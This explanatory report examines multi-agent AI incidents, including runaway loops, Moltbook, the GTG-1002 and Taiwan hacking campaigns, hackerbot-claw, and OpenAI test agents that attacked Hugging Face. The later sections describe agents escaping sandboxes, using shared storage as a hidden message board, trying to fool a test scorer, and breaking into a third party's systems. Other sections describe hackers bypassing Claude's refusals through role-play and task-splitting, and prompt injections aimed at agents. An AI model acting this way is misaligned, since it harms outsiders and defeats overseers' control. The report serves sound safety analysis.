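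The research paper *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (November 2026) uses the story as its main example and describes it as a "real-world incident". In the paper's code, one agent analyses data, another verifies the analysis, and they pass work back and forth forever. According to Anhaia, the Medium article mentioned only "four LangChain agents" (LangChain is a common toolkit for building agents), and the separate roles first appeared in the Tech Startups version. The example therefore seems to rest partly on details added later.

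Something like this may well have happened to GetOnStack, but the only source is a company with a product to sell, and its weekly figures contradict the $47,000 total. That total should therefore not appear in a list of documented losses.

### Runaway bills with better evidence

Overspending by agents is better documented. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue by an independent researcher, lists 63 incidents between 2023 and 2026 in which agents went over budget, each with a quotation from a user or one of the software's maintainers. The incidents come from 21 separate projects, so the problem is not limited to one badly written program. Khan looked specifically for overruns, so does not use the catalogue to estimate how common they are.

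Many overruns involve only one agent. Khan describes a pattern in which a step fails and the agent retries it, at a few cents a time, until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. In August 2026 the chief executive of Maxio told Fortune (2026) that an agent had cost $1,000 in one weekend. That agent was working alone. Such losses fail the interaction test, so a list of overruns is little evidence of multi-agent risk unless it separates agents that repeat their own steps from agents that prompt each other to continue.

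Faults that would allow either kind of loop are easy to find in published code, though they are hazards rather than recorded losses. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports loops with no reliable limit in 47 agent projects. These loops include failed steps that an agent can retry forever and group chats between agents with no maximum number of turns.

This evidence suggests that runaway loops are a common fault in agent software, though nobody has measured how common. The people running the agents have mostly lost their own money. They can see the bill and have good reason to investigate it, so these losses are easier to detect than the extra cents a driver pays for petrol.

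### Stopping a loop

Most of these loops ended because a person noticed them. Waymo's engineers rewrote the software, a technician moved a taxi, and somebody presumably corrected the textbook's price on Amazon. This pattern may partly reflect which cases people hear about. A conversation between two agents that costs a dollar a week could go on for months without anyone finding it.

Simple limits can stop a loop sooner. Anhaia recommends a maximum number of steps, a spending limit for each conversation, and a check for repeated requests. Any of the three would stop two agents that kept asking each other for clarification. Developers can also check for loops before they run the agents. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* gives example code in which the verifying agent always sends the work back and the loop has no exit. Each agent's instructions are valid, and the toolkit's own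 checks find no error. The fault becomes visible only when a tool examines how the agents connect.

Stopping the agents does not necessarily correct what they have written. In AI Village, agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When the people running the project told them so, the agents concluded that the humans were deceiving them, because their logs contained searches for the document and discussions of it. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the episode as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". Agents that joined afterwards could read this history.

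## Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of topic pages, but its rules allow people only to watch. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion, called for the end of humanity and started inventing private languages. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

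Researchers have since collected millions of the posts and found little evidence that the agents were organising themselves. The site did create real dangers, mostly through an unprotected database and people trying to exploit other people's agents.

### How an agent joins and posts

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on its owner's computer, receives requests through messaging apps and uses a language model to carry them out. It can open files, run commands and install "skills", which are add-ons written largely as plain-language instructions.

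Moltbook is one of these skills. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The agent registers with the site, and its owner confirms this by email and with a post on X. The skill then has the agent download a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it, which means reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The owner also writes a file that sets the agent's personality and interests.

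A Moltbook post may reflect the wishes of the agent's owner, the site's checklist, the model's training or something another agent wrote, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone. In the first days, people could also post as agents by sending text to the site from a script. In early February, Moltbook added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but anyone could get a language model to solve it.

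### Registered accounts, active agents and owners

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, counted 44 posts on 28 January, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th. By the morning of 31 January, 6,159 agents had posted or commented. Wiz, a security firm that found the site's database open, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site was advertising 1.5 million registered agents at about that time, but that the database listed only about 17,000 owners. One person could register any number of agents.

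*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records that the site's homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents in February. In June it showed about 2.9 million, of which some 207,000 had a verified owner. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) found posts or comments from only 181,585 agents up to mid-June, and 30,076 of those had posted regularly and at least ten times.

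### Did agents found a religion and plot against people?

On 29 January an account announced that "The Church of Molt is open", with 63 seats left for prophets. The announcement started Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting. Other posts claimed consciousness, declared humanity obsolete or proposed languages that people could not read.

Some of the most widely shared evidence was false. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that several viral screenshots came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). The largest burst of hostility to people came from a script. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found 5,295 copies of a message ending "No more humans", 4,999 of them posted within one minute on 31 January. The copies came from two accounts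 with similar names, which one person probably controlled.

Li tried to measure human influence across the site from the timing of posts. An agent should post at fairly even intervals when it follows a schedule, and at irregular ones when a person tells it to post. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Equal gaps give a score of 0, and gaps of one, one and ten hours give a score above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. The accounts that first posted about Crustafarianism and consciousness were in the human-influenced group. The first to post anti-human content scored between 0.5 and 1.

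However, uneven timing is a weak sign of human control. An agent that checks the site on schedule but posts after only a quarter of its checks, chosen at random, would score about 0.87, and higher if its owner switched the computer off for a few days. A person could also write an agent's beliefs in advance and let it post them on schedule, which would make the agent look autonomous.

Li's main check on the method is also doubtful. Moltbook went offline after the database leak, and owners had to log their agents in again. Li argues that agents under close human control came back first, but writes elsewhere in the paper that the autonomous ones did. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the dates in the paper are about 68 hours apart. 10a Labs recorded posts more than three hours after Li says the shutdown began.

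The timing data therefore cannot show that people wrote most of the posts, but they do show that nobody has traced any of the famous stories to an agent clearly acting alone.

In a survey by Lai and colleagues, 50 of 53 owners had changed their agent's set-up, and about two thirds made changes at least once a week. These owners may be unusually involved, because the researchers had chosen agents whose posts stood out. One owner they interviewed said he "didn't really care too much about what it was saying" as long as the agent earned votes and wasn't marked as spam.

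### How much the agents influenced each other

The agents mostly did not hold conversations or pick up habits from each other, both of which would be expected if they were forming a society. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact copies of others. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days, found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to a discussion they had started.

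In Holtz's study, when one agent replied to another, the second had also replied to the first in about 20% of cases. The rate was 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' study and 1.1% in Li's. The studies cover different periods and samples. Li also counted only comments on posts, while Holtz included replies to comments. All three rates are below those the researchers cite for human social networks, which start at about 20%.

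Habits that looked shared often came from the site's instructions. Agents frequently wrote about "my human", a phrase that Holtz found about 12,000 times in the first few days. Moltbook's skill file had suggested that they "share something you helped your human with today". Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files with the agents' behaviour. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist, and a new checklist in March halved the number of posts per day. Thousands of agents changed together because they followed the same file, so their shared behaviour fails the interaction test, as a common-cause failure does.

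Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for influence more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* and found "interaction without influence". Agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked with, and no agent had a lasting following.

Lai and colleagues did find some convergence over a longer period. They measured how much an agent's posts differed from each other, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. An agent's posts in one week averaged 0.49, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's, and the agents' scores fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. But an agent can become repetitive without copying others. The distance between an agent's posts and the most similar posts by others fell by only about 0.002 a week, and this decline was no longer clear when they compared older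 and newer agents in the same week.

Agents also wrote hundreds of proposals for private languages. Getting other agents to learn and use one would take sustained exchanges, which were rare on the site.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

A similar story about private languages appeared in 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a language that people couldn't understand.

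Researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot valued the objects differently and could not see the other's values. It first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another bot, scoring higher for better deals whether or not its messages were grammatical. When both bots kept learning from this practice, their messages drifted away from English and included lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me".

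The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they let only one bot learn during practice and left the other as it was after it had learned to imitate people. The learning bot then had to use language its partner could handle. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected to the news coverage and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

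The interaction caused the drift, since the drift appeared when both bots adapted to each other and largely stopped when one could not adapt. But it happened in an experiment and harmed nobody, and nothing suggests that the bots were hiding anything.

### The exposed database

The best-documented harm on Moltbook came from an unsecured database and did not depend on anything the agents did. On 31 January, Wiz's researchers visited the site as ordinary users and found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. With this type of database, a public key is safe if the developer also sets rules for who can read and change each record. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, who has said that AI wrote all of the site's code, had not set those rules.

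The key gave access to login credentials for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone who found it could take over any agent or rewrite any post, and Wiz's researchers edited a post to confirm this. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after the researchers first contacted it.

Moltbook exposed people's private data, but Wiz does not report that anyone misused it. Another researcher had independently found the same fault, so others may have too.

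The cause was ordinary insecure software, and a site with a single agent would have exposed that agent's credentials in the same way. Interaction may have added a little to the damage, because some of the private messages between agents contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could use to run up charges. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found keys in public posts. An agent can leak a key without another agent's involvement, but 10a Labs found a post addressed to other agents that read, "What are some of your secret API keys?" 10a Labs did not measure whether such requests worked.

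### Malicious add-ons, scams and hidden instructions

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and marked 18.3% as harmful. That figure overstates the danger. About 70% of the marked posts were flagged for manipulative language, the category in which human reviewers disagreed with the model most often. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.5% of all those classified, counted as malicious, and some of those did no more than falsely predict that civilisation would collapse.

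Some of the remaining malicious posts were serious attempts to do harm. One offered agents citizenship in "MoltGov" if they installed a skill that would have stolen their keys and added their owners' computers to a botnet, a network of machines under an attacker's control. Another advertised free access to a Claude model through an unknown server, whose operator could have read everything the agents sent.

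Many scams involved cryptocurrency. Holtz found 2,050 copies of one advertisement for a Trump-themed coin. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12,470 addresses for receiving Ethereum, of which 3,529 had recorded transactions. Those transactions may have been legitimate, so they do not show how much anyone lost.

Other posts tried prompt injection, which means planting text that a language-model agent will read and mistake for an instruction. The two accounts behind the "No more humans" messages also posted 1,884 greetings containing fake system commands to upvote and follow. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counts 15,915 attacks of all kinds, about 4% of the content it examined, and classes 3.7% of those attacks as traditional prompt injection. In one of its examples, a post contained a hidden instruction for any agent reading it to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username, apparently to find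 out which agents would obey.

Posts that try to trick agents are attempted harms, and 10a Labs did not measure how many agents fell for them. Such attempts can fail, as in *Agents of Chaos*, where an agent on a simulated Moltbook recognised an injection hidden in an image.

Even successful attacks of this kind would only partly pass the interaction test. A person wrote the trap, and an agent that found the same text on an ordinary website would face the same risk. Moltbook added thousands of agents that automatically read strangers' posts and could make them more prominent by voting. According to *Agents in the Wild*, posts about attacks scored six times as high as others. But the votes are unreliable, since one of those posts contained working code for sending 50 votes at once. An injection that made each agent repost it could spread without further help from a person, though that remains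 a prediction.

### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved Moltbook's team into its AI division. The site stayed open. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), as revised in October, analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

In the summer, Lai and colleagues interviewed some owners who were still running agents on Moltbook. One said that his agent had, for a time, given identical replies to different posts. Another had noticed the same accounts turning up in one discussion after another.

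## Cyberattacks that people ran through teams of agents

Most of the attackers on Moltbook tried to trick other people's agents. Since 2025, hackers have also used teams of their own agents to break into companies and government offices. These break-ins did damage, and people who warn about multi-agent risk now cite them. But the hackers set the goals and arranged how the agents would work together, so it is less clear that interaction between the agents caused the harm.

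### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a "handful" of them. Some news coverage confused the number of organisations attacked with the number breached. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting that the group breached at least 30.

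The hackers had written software that ran many copies of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude divided the work into small tasks and gave each one to a separate sub-agent. The software tracked the results and used them to set the next tasks. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers posed as employees of a security firm testing defences, and each task looked harmless on its own.

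Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's blog post on the case. They approved the move from exploring a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen logins, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

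Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check every success it claimed.

The 80–90% figure probably understates what people contributed. It covers the attacks but apparently not the work of building the software that ran them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built this software and that building it was the hardest part. The estimate also misses any work people did with other tools, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Klein described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

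### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic did not name the victims or publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses, that help other organisations check whether the same hackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools can detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that readers could not tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in.

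Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence, The Stack reported. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

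Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations can look for the same hackers, but the public still cannot check Anthropic's account.

The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out that the report also gave no reasons for blaming China, though Anthropic later gave some. Klein mentioned similarities to the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the hackers took lunch breaks on Chinese time and observed Chinese national holidays. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at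 Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted people to notice.

The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic described it. The company benefits from publicity about Claude's abilities, but it also had to admit that hackers had fooled its model and gone undetected for up to two weeks. There is much less evidence about the size of the harm. The hackers stole logins and internal data, but Anthropic has not published how much they took or what the thefts cost the victims.

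### Did the attack need several agents?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) uses GTG-1002 to argue that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group. Anderson also discusses two cases from 2026 in which agents attacked outsiders without being told to, one at Hugging Face and one during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

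Splitting the work evidently helped the hackers. Graham testified that they used many accounts, each with its own copy of Claude, and that the separate tasks often seemed benign but together formed a malicious pattern. But Anthropic also wrote in its report that "the key was role-play", meaning that the hackers pretended to be doing security testing. Anthropic has not published the comparison needed to tell whether the splitting was essential, which would involve giving Claude the whole job at once under the same pretence and seeing whether it refused.

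Even if splitting the work was essential, the hackers did not need agents that interact. People could have divided the work themselves and carried results from one task to the next, though much more slowly. Anthropic's preliminary estimate is that Claude, with one human operator, did the work of a ten-person team, so the agents mainly saved the group from having to find ten skilled hackers.

The agents were also only loosely connected. Claude kept separate records for each target, so an attack on one company did not depend on an attack on another. Within an attack, one agent's findings shaped the next agent's task, but through software the hackers had built for this purpose. Cutting the agents off from each other would have slowed the group down, but it would not have made any single task look more suspicious, since the deception relied on each agent having little information about the rest.

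One of Anthropic's detection systems prompted an investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and the company says it detected the hackers because their activity was sustained. A company that monitors many accounts can find a pattern that isn't visible to any single copy of its model. Anderson is therefore only partly right that Anthropic's monitoring failed because the hackers had spread the harmful work across many agents.

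It is also uncertain how much coordination adds to the agents' abilities. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many security holes as agents working separately, after the researchers adjusted for how much text each set-up processed. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where a group can do more before the defenders respond.

GTG-1002 therefore most resembles the case of the caretaker who turns the heater and the air conditioner to full power by hand. The agents made many more decisions than a heater does, but people designed the coordination and chose the targets.

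### The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026

In a later attack, hackers seem to have left more of the work to the agents. From 1 to 4 July 2026, they used agents to break into Taiwanese government systems, obtain 85 logins and copy more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* (2026).

Most of the details come from Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity firm that found the attackers' archive of about 1,400 working files online. The attackers had combined two free programs for running agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. OpenClaw also runs most Moltbook agents. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the attackers launched 12 waves of attacks with up to eight sub-agents working at once, each on a different target or technique. In separate research sessions, the system looked through published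 security work for methods that suited the government's computers. As in GTG-1002, the attackers presented the job as authorised testing, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

The Financial Times broke the story on 12 August and named Taiwan as the target. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the next day that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Experts suspect Chinese hackers, but neither the ministry nor Dream has confirmed who was responsible.

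Accounts differ on how much the agents did by themselves. Kenny Huang, who chairs the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses, said the attack was believed to be the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. Dream called it "near-autonomous" and wrote that building such a system takes careful tuning. The ministry described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* goes further than any of these sources by stating as fact that China launched a fully autonomous attack. It also misreports the eight sub-agents as eight AI models.

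The ministry's description probably deserves the most weight, because Taiwan's government could examine the affected systems, while Dream worked from the attackers' files. But the ministry had a reason to play down the damage. It said the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

The evidence of harm is better for the attack on Taiwan's government than for GTG-1002 because Taiwan has confirmed the attack. The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* reports that the stolen personnel records belonged to the justice ministry. The exact totals are less certain if they come from logs that the agents wrote, since agents can record successes that never happened, as Claude did in 2025. The attackers also scanned a nuclear safety agency, a government email system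 and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, but those scans should not count as further break-ins.

Interaction between the agents probably mattered most for speed. If the eight sub-agents only divided up the work, a single agent would have needed at most eight times as long, or about a month. That delay might have protected some of the records. The Next Web reports that alerts about the campaign went out from around 20 July, when a single agent that started on 1 July could still have been working. Dream also says the system learned from its mistakes, which a single agent can do by keeping notes.

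Dream writes that "the attacker" extended the operation to the energy companies and other new targets, so it is unclear whether a person or the software chose them. If the software did, there is a somewhat stronger case for calling this a multi-agent harm than there is for GTG-1002, where people entered each target.

*AI agent systems*, a list in the AI Incident Database, includes later reports of similar intrusions at Thailand's finance ministry, healthcare organisations in Argentina and an emergency dispatch service in Taipei. Attackers reportedly used agents as tools in all of them.

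### The hackerbot-claw campaign

In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking projects on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. Many projects there run automatic checks when someone proposes a change. Some had misconfigured these checks, which let outsiders run harmful code on the projects' own systems.

Sharma (2026) gives the most detailed account, in *hackerbot-claw*. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, but supports most of the report with logs from the projects themselves. The attacker targeted at least seven projects between 21 February and 2 March, including ones run by Microsoft and the software company DataDog. Sharma gives the number of successful attacks as four, five and six in different parts of the report. The results for each project show that the attacker's code definitely ran at three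 projects and probably at two more. At a sixth, only part of the code ran.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a program that many organisations use to check software for security holes. The attacker stole an access key that gave control of the whole project. Someone then used the key to hide the project behind an empty copy, delete years of published versions, and upload a suspicious add-on to a site where programmers get their tools. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, had to restore the project and republish the software. The attacker also stole a key to awesome-go, a popular list of programming resources, which would have let them change the list.

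Sources other than security vendors have also confirmed the attacks. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, Robinson (2026) warned on 1 March that the attacks were under way. GitHub has since removed the account, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

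It is less certain that hackerbot-claw acted on its own. Its profile called it an "autonomous security research agent" that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but anyone could have written that. It made six attempts on awesome-go in 18 hours and refined its approach each time, which a determined person could also have done.

### An attack on an AI code reviewer

One of the seven projects, ambient-code, used a Claude model to review proposed changes. Hackerbot-claw tried prompt injection by replacing the project instructions that the model reads before it starts work. The new instructions were to alter a page, save the change and post a false approval.

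Claude recognised the trick, did none of these things, and posted a warning for the project's maintainers. Hackerbot-claw then tried a subtler version that looked like ordinary review guidelines. Claude rejected that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39. Hackerbot-claw was also a Claude model, if its profile was accurate.

As a second safeguard, the project let the reviewer read changes and post comments but not edit files. If the trick had worked, the reviewer could have posted the false approval, which might have persuaded a person to accept the change, but it could not have altered the code.

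This attack on the reviewer was a near miss, and it is the only one of the seven that required the target to be an agent. A person could have written the same instructions, so the attacker did not have to be an agent. The same is true of the damage to Trivy and the other projects, which came from badly configured checks that would also have run a human hacker's code.

Pillar Security (2026) describes another part of the campaign, a prompt that told programmers' AI assistants to do the attacker's work. If any assistant obeyed, hackerbot-claw would have harmed someone through another party's agent.

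Attacks on other companies' agents have reportedly succeeded. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which someone exploited a Claude-based system that sorted problem reports for Cline, a coding tool, and published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. It also lists a $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers reportedly used an internal AI tool. Neither entry mentions an agent on the attacking side. The two cases are evidence that people can turn a company's AI system against it, which requires only one agent.

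## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they found ways to communicate. They also chose the target themselves, whereas the agents that attacked Taiwan's government had been organised into a team and given their target by hackers.

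Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI, and the other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote after working at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, so investigators could read the agents' reasons as well as their actions.

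### From a note in shared storage to an outage

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. Many of these sandboxes downloaded software from the same storage service, Artifactory. The agents shared a login for it, so one agent could leave a file there for another to find.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from these notes. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

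A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Over the following week the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July.

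OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new agents the shared login. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

The outage was a loss to OpenAI itself, though probably a small one. It is unclear whether communication between the agents caused it, because thousands of agents working separately can also overload a service, and OpenAI does not say how much of the traffic consisted of messages.

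### Impossible tasks and a new message board

In an ExploitGym task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Early on 8 July, some of them got out of their sandboxes and onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

That evening, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same storage service, so it asked them for help by putting a message in a folder name. It later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board.

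The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI was not running that check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

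### The break-in and its discovery

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning another agent, 38148c, found logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them for the others. Early on 11 July, the same agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face processes datasets and obtained internal data. That afternoon another agent, JAN183411, became the first to run its own commands on the company's computers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several computing clusters.

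About 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to customers. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

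Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure*, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to discover that test agents were breaking into its internal systems. Its staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had saved. On 20 July, the two companies established that they had been investigating the same agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, more than three weeks after its staff had decided to let the earlier test continue.

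### What Hugging Face lost

Hugging Face disclosed that the attackers had reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It found no sign that they had altered the public models, datasets or apps on its site, which would have put everyone who downloads them at risk. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

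According to OpenAI's more detailed list, its agents ran commands on 41 production "workers", the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They also took users' data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. Some private data ended up in public repositories on Hugging Face because the agents used these to pass files around.

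Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed. The records begin two days before the break-in because Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used to prepare. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days.

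The agents had taken over that outside computer from another victim, a still unknown customer of the cloud computing company Modal, who was renting it to run security tests similar to ExploitGym. Hugging Face at first misattributed this set-up and corrected its account on 30 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also stored files in an account they had entered at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1".

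The attack caused actual harm to outsiders. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's report describe the theft of private code and data and the work of cleaning up, but neither gives a cost in money. According to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

### Evidence that the agents needed each other

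Hugging Face could not have applied the interaction test using only its own records. Even its detailed timeline described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent". Only OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents had taken part and how they had influenced each other.

The break-in depended on several agents building on each other's work. PHASEONE10841 asked for a login, and 38148c found some logins. When 38148c later obtained internal data from Hugging Face, another agent repeated the attack and posted the result on the board, which led hundreds more agents to join. JAN183411 then gained deeper access. Agents could also use credentials that others had obtained. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of a dataset with a credential it had taken from the board.

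The agents also divided up the work. PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and that OpenAI had allowed to work for much longer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. They picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to the successor. During the attack itself, JAN183411 and others assigned agents to different parts of Hugging Face's systems.

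Some agents gave up their chances of passing the test to help the rest. OpenAI shut each agent down once it had submitted an answer, so an agent working alone could never observe the scorer. On the message board, agents recruited volunteers who were close to the end of their budgets. The volunteers arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped running, even though this could make them fail. In a related experiment, a volunteer had to accept what another agent called "permadeath", the permanent loss of the program it was supposed to break into. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the group. It wrote "Sacrifice rational", reasoning that its prospects were already poor.

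These experiments are the clearest case of the group doing something that no single agent could. However, the agents ran them to cheat on the test, and Hugging Face would probably have suffered much the same losses without the experiments.

Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. About 20% of the agents on the board were already working on Hugging Face in some way. Once an agent confirmed that it could read the company's internal files, participation rose quickly to over 90%, although some agents may have taken part only briefly. Agents cut off from the board would not have known there was an attack to join. Some agents that joined also used the others' behaviour as a justification. One recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

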